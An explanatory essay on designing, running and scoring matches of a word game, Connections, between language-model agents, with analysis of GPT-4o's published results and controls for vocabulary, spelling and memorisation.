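Even the intended formula can pick bad targets, because it ranks words by the difference between two scores, not by how likely the partner is to succeed. A word that scores 1 for the guessers and −4 for the setter would rank above a word that scores 5 and 1, even though the guessers are much less familiar with the first word.

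At the start, the clue-giver has no information about the players, so it gives them all the same vector and chooses words at random. After each turn, it adds a small multiple of the target word's embedding to a player's vector if that player named the word, and subtracts the same amount if the player failed. The other guessers also add a multiple of the embedding to their vector for the clue-giver, who presumably chose a familiar word.

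For example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers, one for medicine and one for television. Medical words have the embedding (1, 0), television words have (0, 1), and the multiple is 0.1. If the partner understands a clue to "catheter" and the setter does not, the partner's medical number goes up by 0.1 and the setter's goes down by 0.1. Each medical word is then 1.22 times as likely as each television word to be the next target, and after ten such turns it is 7.4 times as likely. If the setter had understood the clues too, both numbers would have risen together and the odds would not have changed, so the rule has no effect when the copies always answer alike.

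The scoring also does not account for how hard the clue was. The guesser who answered "Castilian" would lose points on languages, even though the answer fitted the clue and showed some knowledge of the topic.

Parikh and Ghosal left the rule for future work. Their much simpler prompt told the guessers to find a random word that fitted the letters and write a meaningful clue to it, without asking them to consider what the partner or the setter might know. Their results therefore don't test the rule. Their game log would also have provided little information for the rule to use, because a block ended the turn before the partner answered, and half the clues in the "xenophobia" game were blocked.

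A method based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with new evidence, would take difficulty into account. Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024) tried one in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*. They used Codenames, in which a clue-giver uses one-word clues to point a partner to their team's words on a board of 25. Their clue-giver considered four possible partners, each with a different embedding, and initially treated them as equally likely. After every guess, it multiplied each partner's probability by the chance that this partner would have made that guess, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. A wrong guess after a vague clue hardly changes the probabilities, since any of the four partners might have made it.

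A Bayesian clue-giver that allowed for random noise in how its partner understood a clue won 87 percent of its games with partners whose embeddings were not among its four. The best clue-giver that assumed a single fixed embedding won 72 percent. Allowing for noise helped the Bayesian clue-giver with unfamiliar partners but lost it some games with partners it modeled correctly. Guessers that used the same approach to learn about an unfamiliar clue-giver did badly. Bills and colleagues suggest that these guessers learned more slowly because they had to use each clue to learn about both the board and the clue-giver.

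These games were between programs, with no opponent listening in. In Connections, the clue-giver would have to keep one set of probabilities for each partner and another for the setter. It could look for cultural differences as well as personal ones. *Communicate to Play* (2024) describes a Codenames player that infers its partner's cultural background from their play, and gives the example of "boot", which is part of a car in Britain and a kind of shoe in the United States. With B showing, two British guessers could try the clue "storage space in a car" against an American setter.

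### Reasoning about the other's reasoning

Bayes' rule can also describe how a listener interprets a single clue. In the rational speech act model, a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will take them, and the listener works out what the speaker meant by considering what else the speaker could have said. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one object in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

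1. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each. On hearing "circle", the listener is certain.
2. A speaker who means the blue circle sees that "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, and so says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. A speaker who means the blue square has two equally good words, and says "blue" or "square" with probability 1/2 each.
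3. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the 1/2 for the square with the 1/3 for the circle. After rescaling, the square has a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4.

The listener leans towards the square because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The full model also penalizes long or awkward phrases and has a setting for how strictly the speaker picks the best phrase.

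In Connections, this inference is less reliable because the clue-giver has a good reason to avoid the plainest clue. Lupu and colleagues extend the model to include an eavesdropper (here, the setter). They score a clue by adding the logarithm of the chance that the partner gets it to the logarithm of the chance that the setter misses it, with a weight on each. If both weights are 1, the best clue has the highest product of partner hit rate and setter failure rate, as in the table of four clues. To interpret such a clue, the partner has to consider what the clue-giver expects the setter to think, which is why these games are candidates for testing theory of mind.

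The weights are useful because being overheard does not always matter. In Decrypto, Lupu and colleagues set the second weight to zero when an interception could not affect the result. Similarly, being overheard does not matter in Connections when the target is the secret word, because the setter may not block it.

The clue-giver cannot be sure that its target is the secret word. Let *h* be the probability that it is, and suppose again that the partner and the setter each get the clue with probability *p*, independently. The chance of success is then *p*(1 − (1 − *h*)*p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/(2(1 − *h*)). This optimum is one half when *h* is zero, as before, and rises to 1 when *h* is one half. So the clue-giver should give the plainest clue it can if it thinks the target is at least 50% likely to be the secret word. If winning is worth more than a letter, it should do so at a lower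 *h*.

This advice could have helped Parikh and Ghosal's agents. After getting the last letter they needed, they sometimes gave many clues for very uncommon words before trying a much more obvious one.

### How people choose clues

People may not reason this much. In *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning*, Shen, Hofer and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with a total of 1,460 people, using a simplified version of Codenames. Some participants chose an adjective from a short list to point to two nouns, and others saw an adjective and chose the two nouns it seemed to point to. The researchers compared several ways of predicting these choices.

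The best predictor in most cases was co-occurrence, or how often the adjective and noun appear next to each other in books, adjusted for how common the adjective is. When the nouns were "heart" and "phone", people strongly preferred "empty", the adjective that appears with them most often, while Word2Vec predicted "insane". In the third experiment, which used the same sets of words for both roles, co-occurrence predicted the most popular answer 59 percent of the time for listeners and 51 percent for clue-givers. Word2Vec predicted it 44 and 38 percent of the time, and chance would give 33 percent.

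Co-occurrence did worse than chance for clue-givers in the second experiment. Shen and colleagues think this was because the word pairs they had chosen were often missing from the book data.

The fourth experiment compared plain association with the rational speech act model, using words for which the two made different predictions. Plain association matched the listeners' most popular answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 47 to 55 percent for versions of the model with an extra layer of reasoning. For clue-givers, the figures were 65 percent for plain association and 48 to 50 percent for those versions of the model.

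This is good evidence that people can play such a game largely by association, and a language model that does well at Connections may be doing the same. It is weaker evidence that people do not reason about each other. Shen and colleagues selected the cases where the predictions differed most, and in many of these the extra reasoning magnified differences in association so small that a person might never notice them. Their participants also had no opponent and did not play repeated rounds in which they could get to know a partner.

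A later study, *Contextual Flexibility Guides Communication in a Cooperative Language Game* (Kumar, Garg and Hawkins, 2021), gave people more freedom and got a different result. It analysed games by 75 pairs, in which the clue-giver could use any word and had up to three tries to point to two words on a board of twenty. The best predictions came from combining human word associations with pragmatic reasoning. Clue-givers also learned from mistakes, usually giving a clue closer to the missed word after the partner had found only one of the two.

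However, people do not search very hard for a good clue. Kovacs, Wilson and Kumar (2022), in *Fast and frugal memory search for communication*, asked clue-givers in the same game to type three to eight possible clues before choosing one. More than half the time they chose the first, even for moderately difficult pairs of words, where later clues worked slightly better.

Using the first association that comes to mind should do more harm in Connections, because the setter is likely to think of it too. Parikh and Ghosal warn that familiar pairs such as "Sun-Moon" and "Hero-Villain" lead partners to the right answer but are easy for the setter to block.

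A software clue-giver can test its clues before giving one. It could write ten clues, show each to twenty fresh copies of the model, and count how many name the target word. If it has information about the players, it could describe the partner to half the copies and the setter to the other half, then choose the clue with the best chance that the partner gets it and the setter misses it. If the partner and the setter are both plain copies of the model, the two hit rates will be the same apart from chance. The best clue is then one that about half the copies get, and it earns a letter at most a quarter of the time.

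## Running and scoring a match

Software agents need a program to carry messages between them and apply the rules, whereas people playing Connections can hear each other's answers and argue about them. In *clembench*, a collection of conversational games for testing language models, Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) call this program the Game Master. It prompts each player in turn, checks that the reply has the required form, and passes on only what the other players should see.

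### One clue, step by step

1. The program draws a secret word from a list, logs it, and shows all the players its first letter.
2. It asks the clue-giver for a target word, and checks that the word starts with the revealed letters and is not on a list of banned words.
3. It asks the clue-giver for a clue, and checks that the clue does not contain the target word or a close relative of it.
4. It sends the clue to the setter and to each partner separately, so that nobody sees anyone else's answer.
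5. It checks every answer for the right starting letters and for banned words, and asks again if an answer fails.
6. It compares the answers with the target word. If the setter has named the secret word, the program cancels that answer.
7. It records a block, a reveal or a miss, and after a reveal it shows everyone the next letter.
8. Another guesser becomes the clue-giver, and the program goes back to step 2. The match ends when a partner understands a clue to the secret word, or when the clues run out.

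The target word has to be chosen before the clue is given. If the clue-giver could pick its target afterwards, it could agree with whatever its partner said. Parikh and Ghosal got this right because their log records the target first, as a word the guesser thought of "mentally".

In the sample game, only words the setter had blocked were banned. Words that everybody missed stayed available, so a clue-giver could try the same target again with a better clue. That seems fair, but the log should flag repeats, because researchers learn less from three clues for one word than from one clue for each of three words.

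Announcements between turns also need some care. If the program normally announces the setter's wrong guesses but announces nothing when it cancels a block, the guessers could infer from the silence that they had hit on the secret word. It is safer to announce only the outcome, plus the word itself after a block.

Researchers also have to choose a sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt each time. That is harmless in Taboo, but in Connections, if the setter and the partner are copies of one model with the same prompt, they will answer every clue alike and the guessers will never earn a letter. Chalamalasetti and colleagues ran their games at zero. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, ran a newer version of the collection at 1. Parikh and Ghosal give no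 temperature for their games, which makes their results harder to reproduce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since doing so changes the behaviour under study.

### Asking the partner even after a block

In Parikh and Ghosal's program, a block ended the turn before the partner had answered. This makes sense when people play in person, because the setter has just said the word aloud. In an experiment, though, it means losing the partner's answer, which is half of what researchers want to know about the clue.

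A block can result from either of two mistakes by the clue-giver. If the partner would also have named the word, the clue was too easy. If only the setter understood the clue, the clue-giver misjudged who knows what, which is a worse mistake because the game is about making that judgment. Scorers need the partner's answer to tell the two cases apart.

The remedy is for the program to make one more request per blocked clue to collect the partner's answer. It logs the answer but doesn't show it to the players, so the match continues as it otherwise would. Each clue then has one of four results (both right, setter only, partner only, neither), and the clue is blocked in the first two. With several partners, the log should record each one's answer, because one correct answer is enough for a reveal, and the reveal alone doesn't show how the others did.

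### When two words count as the same

Parikh and Ghosal published the log of one complete game, with "xenophobia" as the secret word. The last two columns of this table score it under two rules. Strict matching accepts only the exact secret word, and lenient matching also accepts another form of it.

| Clue | Target word | Setter | Partner | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodblock printing technique | xylograph | xylography | xylography | miss | block |
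| Leaf pigment category | xanthophyll | xanthophyll | not asked | block | block |
| Mysterious language phenomenon | xenoglossy | xenoglossy | not asked | block | block |
| Sword-shaped leaves | xiphophyllous | xiphoid | xiphophyllous | reveal | reveal |
| Foreign rock inclusion | xenolithic | xenolith | xenolith | miss | block |
| Alien life formation | xenogenesis | xenogenesis | not asked | block | block |
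| Dry eye condition | xerophthalmia | xerophthalmia | not asked | block | block |
| Fear of foreigners | xenophobia | xenophobia (cancelled) | xenophobia | win | win |

Parikh and Ghosal used strict matching and got 1 reveal, 2 misses and 4 blocks. Lenient matching gives 1 reveal, no misses and 6 blocks.

In both recorded misses, the setter and the partner gave the same answer, and it suited the clue better than the target did. Xylography is a printing technique, while a xylograph is the engraving or the print. "Foreign rock inclusion" describes a thing, so the noun "xenolith" is a more natural answer than the adjective "xenolithic". The listeners understood the clues, but the clue-giver had written them for the wrong form of the word.

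The guessers would have earned the same single letter under either rule, but the advice to the clue-giver would be different. Strict scoring suggests that some clues were too hard and others too easy, whereas under lenient scoring every failed clue was too easy. In other games, the rule could also change how many letters the guessers earn. For example, if the partner had been the only one to say "xenolith", lenient matching would have produced a reveal.

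Lenient matching is harder to program than it looks. Hakimov and colleagues had a similar problem with their word lists for Taboo, and used ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words, to link inflected forms to their base forms. That would match "commas" with "comma", but probably not "xenolithic" with "xenolith", because the adjective is a separate word built from the noun. A list of whole word families would match those too, but would be much too lenient late in a game. When the board shows PRECIPITAT, nearly every possible target belongs to the same family as "precipitate", so a partner could hardly guess wrong.

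A workable compromise is to allow lenient matching for blocks and reveals but require an exact match for the secret word. Whatever the rule, it has to be the same for the setter and the partner, and researchers should choose it before play starts. If the log keeps the raw answers, they can also rescore the match under the other rule. But rescoring can't show how the game would have gone under that rule. If a miss had counted as a reveal, the players would have had another letter, and every later clue might have been different.

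### GPT-4o's nineteen games

Parikh and Ghosal report games for 19 secret words, each with one setter and two guessers, all run by GPT-4o. They let every game continue until the guessers found the word. In the table below, the number of letters showing at the end is the number of reveals plus one for the first letter. The clue counts, like theirs, leave out the winning clue.

| Secret word | Letters showing at the end | Reveals | Misses | Blocks | Clues |
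|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xenophobia | XE | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| kaleidoscope | K | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| entrepreneur | ENTRE | 4 | 12 | 26 | 42 |
| uppercases | UPPERCASE | 8 | 20 | 18 | 46 |
| labyrinthine | LABYRINTHI | 9 | 26 | 12 | 47 |
| laboriously | LABORI | 5 | 21 | 23 | 49 |
| encyclopedia | ENCYCL | 5 | 17 | 38 | 60 |
| villeinage | VILLE | 4 | 30 | 40 | 74 |
| exploration | EXPLOR | 5 | 54 | 22 | 81 |
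| photosystem | PHOTOSY | 6 | 31 | 48 | 85 |
| elaborately | ELABORAT | 7 | 48 | 35 | 90 |
| goldfish | GOLDFIS | 6 | 42 | 53 | 101 |
| revolving | REVOLVI | 6 | 58 | 37 | 101 |
| precaution | PRECAU | 5 | 54 | 47 | 106 |
| multinomial | MULTI | 4 | 45 | 59 | 108 |
| precipitate | PRECIPITAT | 9 | 39 | 68 | 116 |
| metamorphosis | METAMORP | 7 | 39 | 71 | 117 |
| circumvented | CIRCUMVENT | 9 | 83 | 72 | 164 |
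| conjunction | CONJUN | 5 | 123 | 45 | 173 |
| **Total** | | **105** | **745** | **725** | **1,575** |

The paper does not give totals, so the ones here come from adding up its table. Of 1,575 clues, 6.7 percent were reveals, 47.3 percent misses and 46.0 percent blocks. The guessers needed 15 clues per letter on average. Two guessers who cannot tell the listeners apart could at best average about four, if the setter's and partner's guesses are independent.

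The guessers lost most of these games under the rules that Parikh and Ghosal suggest. Thirteen of the 19 games went past the 50-clue limit, and the game for "laboriously" ended on the fiftieth clue.

Parikh and Ghosal's table has slightly more misses than blocks, although they write that the setter blocked an overwhelming number of clues, which they attribute to all the players being the same model. Some of the misses are probably disguised blocks, like the two in the "xenophobia" game, but nobody can tell how many without the other 18 logs.

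The second column shows a different weakness. Three players could all see GOLDFIS and still had not finished the game, and the same happened with PRECIPITAT and LABYRINTHI. By then the guessers had all the letters they could use. This may be partly because the prompts never instructed the clue-giver to go for the secret word. Some of the secrets were also awkward. When UPPERCASE is showing, the obvious target is "uppercase", but strict matching doesn't accept that as the secret. "Circumvented" has the same problem. A word list for the game should contain only base forms, as the lists for Taboo and Wordle in the clembench collection do.

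GPT-4o is an old model. It appeared in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), and several generations have followed it. Nobody seems to have published a run of Connections with a newer model, so GPT-4o's 15 clues per letter may not be typical of current systems. Newer models would not necessarily do better, because although one would probably finish "goldfish" sooner, in self-play it would also be a better setter.

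### How alike were the setter and the partner?

The setter named the target word for 46 percent of the clues. Of the 850 clues where the setter missed the target, the partner named it for only 105, or 12 percent. If the two had been equally good at guessing and their guesses had been independent, the partner should have named the target for 46 percent of those 850 clues as well, and the guessers would have earned about 390 letters.

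The formula for correlated listeners from the discussion of clues quantifies this gap. With two guessers, the chance of a reveal is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), where *p* is each listener's chance of being right and *r* is the correlation between them.

1. Assume that the partner would have been right as often as the setter, so that *p* = 0.460 for both.
2. Then *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.248, which is the reveal rate to expect if *r* is zero.
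3. The actual rate was 0.067, so 1 − *r* = 0.067/0.248 = 0.27.
4. The implied correlation is therefore about 0.73.

This estimate is rough, mainly because of the missing answers. The first step in effect assumes that the partner would have named about 620 of the 725 blocked words, though it was never asked to. The correlation would be 0.87 if the partner would have named all of them and −0.25 if it would have named none. The assumption is reasonable, since both players were GPT-4o and had much the same prompt for answering clues, but the data alone barely narrow the range of possible correlations.

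Strict matching could bias the estimate in either direction. A shared answer such as "xenolith" counts as two failures when it should count as two successes. In other cases, only the partner may have given a variant of the target, and so lost a letter that lenient matching would have awarded.

A correlation of 0.73, if it is right, would mean that most clues worked on nearly every copy of GPT-4o or on hardly any. Copies given the same prompt draw their answers separately, so for any single clue, one copy's success does not make another's more likely. The correlation arises because some clues are easier than others. It doesn't show that the copies shared peculiar habits, since a clue like "Dry eye condition" may be easy for every educated listener or for GPT-4o in particular. Researchers would have to put the same clues to people or to other models to find out.

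### Which scores to report

Six scores cover most of what a match can show:

- The reveal, block and miss rates are the shares of clues with each outcome. They should leave out clues to the secret word, which the setter cannot block.
- Clues per letter is the number of clues divided by the number of reveals. It has no value for a game without reveals, such as the one for "kaleidoscope".
- The setter's and partners' hit rates are the shares of clues that each player answered correctly, whatever the outcome. They require the answers that Parikh and Ghosal did not collect.
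- The both-right rate is the share of clues that the setter and a partner both understood. Together with the hit rates, it gives the correlation directly, with no need for the assumption in the last calculation.
- The win rate is the share of games that the guessers won within the limit.
- The violation rate is the share of requests to which a player replied with a banned word, the wrong starting letters or an illegal clue. It should include mistakes that the player corrected when asked again.

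The total number of clues is a poor way to compare games with different secret words, though it is the most obvious score and Parikh and Ghosal order their table by it. By that score, the guessers did much better on "kaleidoscope", which took 8 clues, than on "labyrinthine", which took 47. But they earned no letters for "kaleidoscope", while for "labyrinthine" they earned a letter with 19 percent of their clues, the highest rate in the table.

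Part of the difference comes from the dictionary. Parikh and Ghosal point out that few words start with X and many start with C, so guessers have a better chance of guessing a secret word by chance if it starts with X. The secret words in their two longest games, "conjunction" and "circumvented", both started with C. Length matters too, because a longer word has more letters to reveal. The count also includes any clues the guessers used after they had enough letters to identify the word, when getting past the setter was no longer the problem.

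Pooling the clues from all the games also gives long games more weight. The "conjunction" and "circumvented" games supply more than a fifth of the 1,575 clues. Weighting all 19 games equally gives an average reveal rate of 7.8 percent, compared with 6.7 percent when the clues are pooled.

None of these scores has a human benchmark yet. Schlangen and colleagues report human scores for four of the clembench games. People followed the rules in every game and averaged 86.93 out of 100 for quality, against 82.23 for OpenAI's o3-mini. It is hard to say how bad 15 clues per letter is until people have played Connections with the same words and matching rule.

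### Following the rules and playing well

A model can do badly at a game because it plays poorly or because it keeps making illegal moves. Chalamalasetti and colleagues score the two separately. If a player's reply breaks the rules, the Game Master program may send a reminder and prompt it again, but it aborts the game if the player still gets it wrong after a set number of attempts. The percentage played is the share of games that reach the end, and quality is the average score in those games, from 0 to 100. In Taboo, a pair scores 100 for succeeding on the first guess, 50 on the second, 33 on the third, and 0 for failing.

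The clemscore is the average percentage played across all the games in the collection, multiplied by the average quality and divided by 100.

A quality score can be very misleading by itself. In the 2023 results for Taboo, a small open model called Vicuna scored a perfect 100 for quality, while GPT-4 scored 76. But Vicuna had finished only 3 of its 59 games, and GPT-4 had finished 95 percent. Multiplying quality by the share of games finished gives Vicuna 5 and GPT-4 72. A model that finishes no games has no quality score. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) gives a version of the formula that leaves such games out of the quality average but still counts them as zero percent played.

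The two abilities can also improve at different times. Huq and Madhyastha (2026), in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, trained a small model on the clembench games in three stages. In the first stage, the model imitated complete successful games, which raised the percentage played from 29 to 86 and quality from 42 to 53. The next two stages trained it on single moves. Quality rose to 69, while the percentage played fell to 83. These are single training runs, but the pattern is clear, and the combined score alone would not show it.

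The strongest models now have little trouble following the rules in such games. In Hakimov and colleagues' English results, GPT-5.4 finished 98 percent of its games with a quality score of 94, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished 94 percent with a score of 90. Apertus, a model with 8 billion parameters, finished 53 percent with a score of 40. Some failures may come from the referee program rather than the model. In a few combinations of game and language, models finished almost no games, which Hakimov and colleagues attributed to the program that reads the replies. Researchers should therefore check illegal moves before attributing them to the model.

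Connections needs two changes to this scheme. First, the game is too long to abort for one illegal move. Each clue takes at least four requests (a target word, a clue, the setter's answer and a partner's), so a game of 50 clues takes at least 200. A model that failed for good on 1 percent of requests would finish about 13 percent of such games. It would be better to cancel the clue, record the violation, and abort the game only after several failures in a row.

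Second, clembench usually scores quality for the players as a team. That works when all the players share a goal, as in Taboo. In Connections, the setter plays against the guessers, so a model that got better at both roles might have the same reveal rate in self-play as before. Each role therefore needs its own score against a fixed opponent. *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (2025) uses a deterministic opposing team because a language model in that role could make the same game turn out differently each time. Using the same language model as setter for every pair of guessers would not remove that randomness, but it would make the opposition equally strong for each pair.

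### Counting games instead of clues

Clues within a game have the same secret word and often the same starting letters, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In the GPT-4o games, the setter blocked 26 percent of the clues for "labyrinthine" and 63 percent for "encyclopedia". The 1,575 clues therefore provide less evidence than 1,575 independent clues would, and researchers learn more from a new game than from another 50 clues in an old one.

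Miller describes the standard correction, a clustered standard error. A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment. The clustered version adds up the deviations within each group first, so clues whose scores rise and fall together count as less evidence. In one reading-comprehension test with several questions on each passage, Miller found the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

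The block rate in the GPT-4o games has an ordinary standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Grouping the clues by game raises it to 3.2 points, so the 1,575 clues give about as precise an estimate as 240 independent ones would. Grouping raises the reveal rate's standard error only from 0.6 to 0.7 points.

Even the larger figures are probably too small, because 19 games is a small sample. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this kind of correction. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated data and found that both ordinary and clustered intervals were too narrow when samples were small. Resampling the data at random did not solve the problem in their simplest test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups. For Connections, that would mean drawing complete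 games with all their clues. Games are the right unit to resample, but 19 is still too few. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

For a plain proportion such as the win rate, they recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well for small samples. The guessers won 6 of the 19 games within 50 clues, or 32 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 15 to 54 percent, so the results are consistent with a true win rate as low as one in six or as high as one in two. With 100 games, the interval would extend about nine points either way.

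Playing the same word many times makes its score steadier but doesn't show how agents would do on other words, so it is no substitute for using more words. If each of 20 words appears in five games, the 100 games form 20 independent groups, one for each word.

When two teams have played the same words against the same setter, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each word and averaging the differences. Hard words lower both teams' scores, so their effect largely cancels out. If the teams' scores vary equally from word to word and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison, as doubling the number of words would.

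## Separating coordination from vocabulary and memory

GPT-4o's guessers earned a letter from only one clue in 15. More games would give a more precise reveal rate but would not explain why it was so low. Some clues may have failed because the clue-giver misjudged the other players, which is what Parikh and Ghosal wanted to measure. Others may have failed because a player couldn't think of a word, couldn't match it to the letters on the board, or broke a rule. Some clues may have succeeded only because they were stock definitions that the partner had memorised. Researchers can test for each of these causes separately, mostly with single requests that cost far less than a match.

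### Finding a word that fits

GPT-4o clearly knows rare words, since it produced "xiphophyllous", but the narrow range of words it uses may be a bigger problem. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, used a standard psychological test in which people name words that begin with F. Their 106 human participants produced 476 different words between them. GPT-4o, prompted to answer as each of those people in turn, produced 128, and GPT-4.1 produced 73. People also named common words more often than rare ones, whereas GPT-4o had almost no such preference.

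A narrow range of clue words should hurt in Connections because blocked words can't be used again in the same game. The clue-giver first uses its favourite words, which a copy of the same model playing the setter can easily guess and block, and then has to turn to odder ones. The scores would show a run of blocks followed by a run of misses.

As a control, a program can search a dictionary for every permitted word that starts with the revealed letters, which shows how many words the clue-giver could choose from. With GOLDFI showing, it could pick "goldfinch", "goldfield" or "goldfish". With GOLDFIS showing, only "goldfish" and its inflections are left, so a clue-giver that can't produce the word hasn't misjudged another player. Researchers can also give the clue-giver the list and replay the turn. If it then earns more letters, part of its difficulty was finding words.

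### Matching the letters

Before a language model reads text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, so the model has to learn which letters each token contains. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compared models that read tokens with models that read bytes, roughly one per letter. The token models spelled between 52 and 82 percent of words correctly, while the byte models spelled almost all of them correctly. On random strings, the token models also scored about 99 percent, presumably because such strings break into very short tokens.

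Connections depends on the order of letters, which is harder for models than counting them. In *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), GPT-4o counted a given letter in a word correctly 89 percent of the time, but gave the position of its first or last occurrence correctly only about 64 percent of the time. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that every model tested gave the first letter of a token correctly at least 94 percent of the time, but accuracy fell for later letters. A model may therefore have no trouble with C but some trouble with CATAM.

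A violation rate that rises as more letters appear indicates a spelling problem. Parikh and Ghosal's results can't show this, because their program prompted the model again whenever a word had the wrong letters, and their table leaves out the retries.

Researchers can replay the clues without the prefix to test whether the listener has trouble using it. The prefix rules out wrong answers, so a listener that does better without it is having trouble using it. Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *CulturalCrosswords*, using 53 crosswords in 42 languages. They gave 11 model configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the same clues with no help, with the length of each answer, and with the length plus about a quarter of the letters. All 11 improved at each step, so letters seem to help current models, although these letters were scattered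 through the word instead of forming a prefix.

In their results, knowing the answer's length raised scores on clues with several good answers by 22.8 points when only the reference answer counted, but by 8.4 points when listed alternatives counted too. For example, GPT-5.5 switched from "Coca-Cola" to "Coke" when given the length. A replay without the prefix should likewise accept other sensible answers, or the letters will seem to help more than they do.

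### Following the rules and giving a good clue

When a model breaks a rule, the mistake can look like bad judgment. If a clue contains its own target word and the program doesn't catch it, the setter will probably block it, and researchers may conclude that the clue was too easy. If a listener repeats a banned word, the error may be logged as an ordinary miss. The simplest control is to give the model some letters and a list of banned words and ask for any legal word, with no clue and no partner.

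*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) measured rule-following and clue quality separately. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS 20B, described the words on 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, Gemma followed the rules on 91 percent of cards. GPT-OSS followed them on 97 percent when it could reason first and on 72 percent when it couldn't. The study also tested software that stopped the models from writing forbidden words, and a method that suppressed the forbidden concepts inside Gemma.

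People then tried to guess the words from the descriptions. They succeeded 23 percent of the time when the models had only been told the rules, and 38 percent when software enforced them. They succeeded 31 percent of the time with the method that suppressed concepts, although Gemma broke the rules on 44 percent of cards. Each figure is based on a few dozen guesses, so the ranking is uncertain, but a low violation rate doesn't guarantee good clues.

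Gemma and GPT-OSS were even weaker as guessers. Candussio and colleagues gave them people's descriptions and checked which tokens they assigned the highest probability as the start of the answer. Neither model ever ranked the right token first. On ten words that all the participants described, Gemma ranked it in the top ten 30 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 1 percent. People given other people's descriptions correctly guessed 85 percent of the words when the describer had time to prepare and 95 percent when the description was spontaneous.

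With guessers this weak, a pair would earn hardly any letters however well the clue-giver judged its partner. But the result covers only these two models, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave clues and never guessed. The test also put GPT-OSS at a disadvantage, because it normally reasons before it answers and here had to answer at once.

### Clues the model already knows

Some clues work because the clue and the answer often appear together in crosswords and reference books. A partner may guess "xanthophyll" from "leaf pigment category" without considering who gave the clue. When the setter is a copy of the partner, both will know such pairs, so the both-right rate will be high and memory can lower the score. Against a setter that knows fewer of them, the same clues earn letters, so memory can raise the score and look like good coordination.

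*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) shows how much familiar wording can matter. In one of its 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, answering without extended reasoning, got 84.9 percent of the originals right but 50.7 percent of the altered versions. People got 50.5 percent of the originals and 80.5 percent of the altered versions right. To test for memorisation, the researchers also gave the models the first 40 percent of each original and asked them to continue it word for word. Models did better on the riddles they had memorised, but worse on the altered versions of those riddles.

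Clues in Connections are too short for that completion test, so invented words are a better control. Every player could receive a glossary that defines, for example, a "quorbin" as a boat with three hulls and a "quorbel" as a hat for weddings. If the letters QUORB were showing and the clue was "something a guest might wear", no player could reach "quorbel" by remembering a crossword clue. *SynthWorlds* (2025) and *MemoReason* (2026) apply the same idea to documents, replacing real names with fictional ones.

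*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to invent words, in which a program generates strings that imitate the letter patterns of real words and discards any that appear in word lists. A string that passes this check may still have occurred in the training data. Invented words may also be easier to spell, as the random strings were, so a better score with them doesn't necessarily mean that memory was the problem.

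### Giving every guesser the same clues

A wrong guess can come from a poor clue or a poor guesser. To separate the two, researchers can give every guesser the same clues, taken from a fixed set of clues that people have already solved.

Gevers and Daelemans (2025), in *Do You Get the Hint?*, tested language models on Concept, a board game in which the clue-giver marks icons and never speaks. For example, "building" and "metal", together with a blue, white and red flag, stand for the Eiffel Tower. They collected 1,103 English rounds that people had played online and gave the clues to seven models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Small 24B, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS 120B. People had solved 92 percent of the rounds. The models solved 27 to 35 percent when they were given the final set of clues and ten guesses, and 21 to 31 percent when they were given the clues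 in stages, along with the wrong guesses people had made.

Most of these clues were good enough for people, so the guessers must be largely to blame. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that the models have trouble inferring what the clue-giver intends and abandoning a wrong first idea. But some errors were simpler. Models often repeated an answer the prompt listed as wrong, and sometimes named something that wasn't a building when the first clue was "building". In Connections, these would count as failures to obey constraints.

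The gap between people and models is also smaller than it looks. People could guess as often as they liked, but solved only 63 percent of the rounds within ten guesses. The models' lower score with staged clues is not good evidence that they misread intentions. In that version, the models had only as many guesses as the people had used, often fewer than ten, and the clue-givers had been responding to the people's mistakes rather than the models'.

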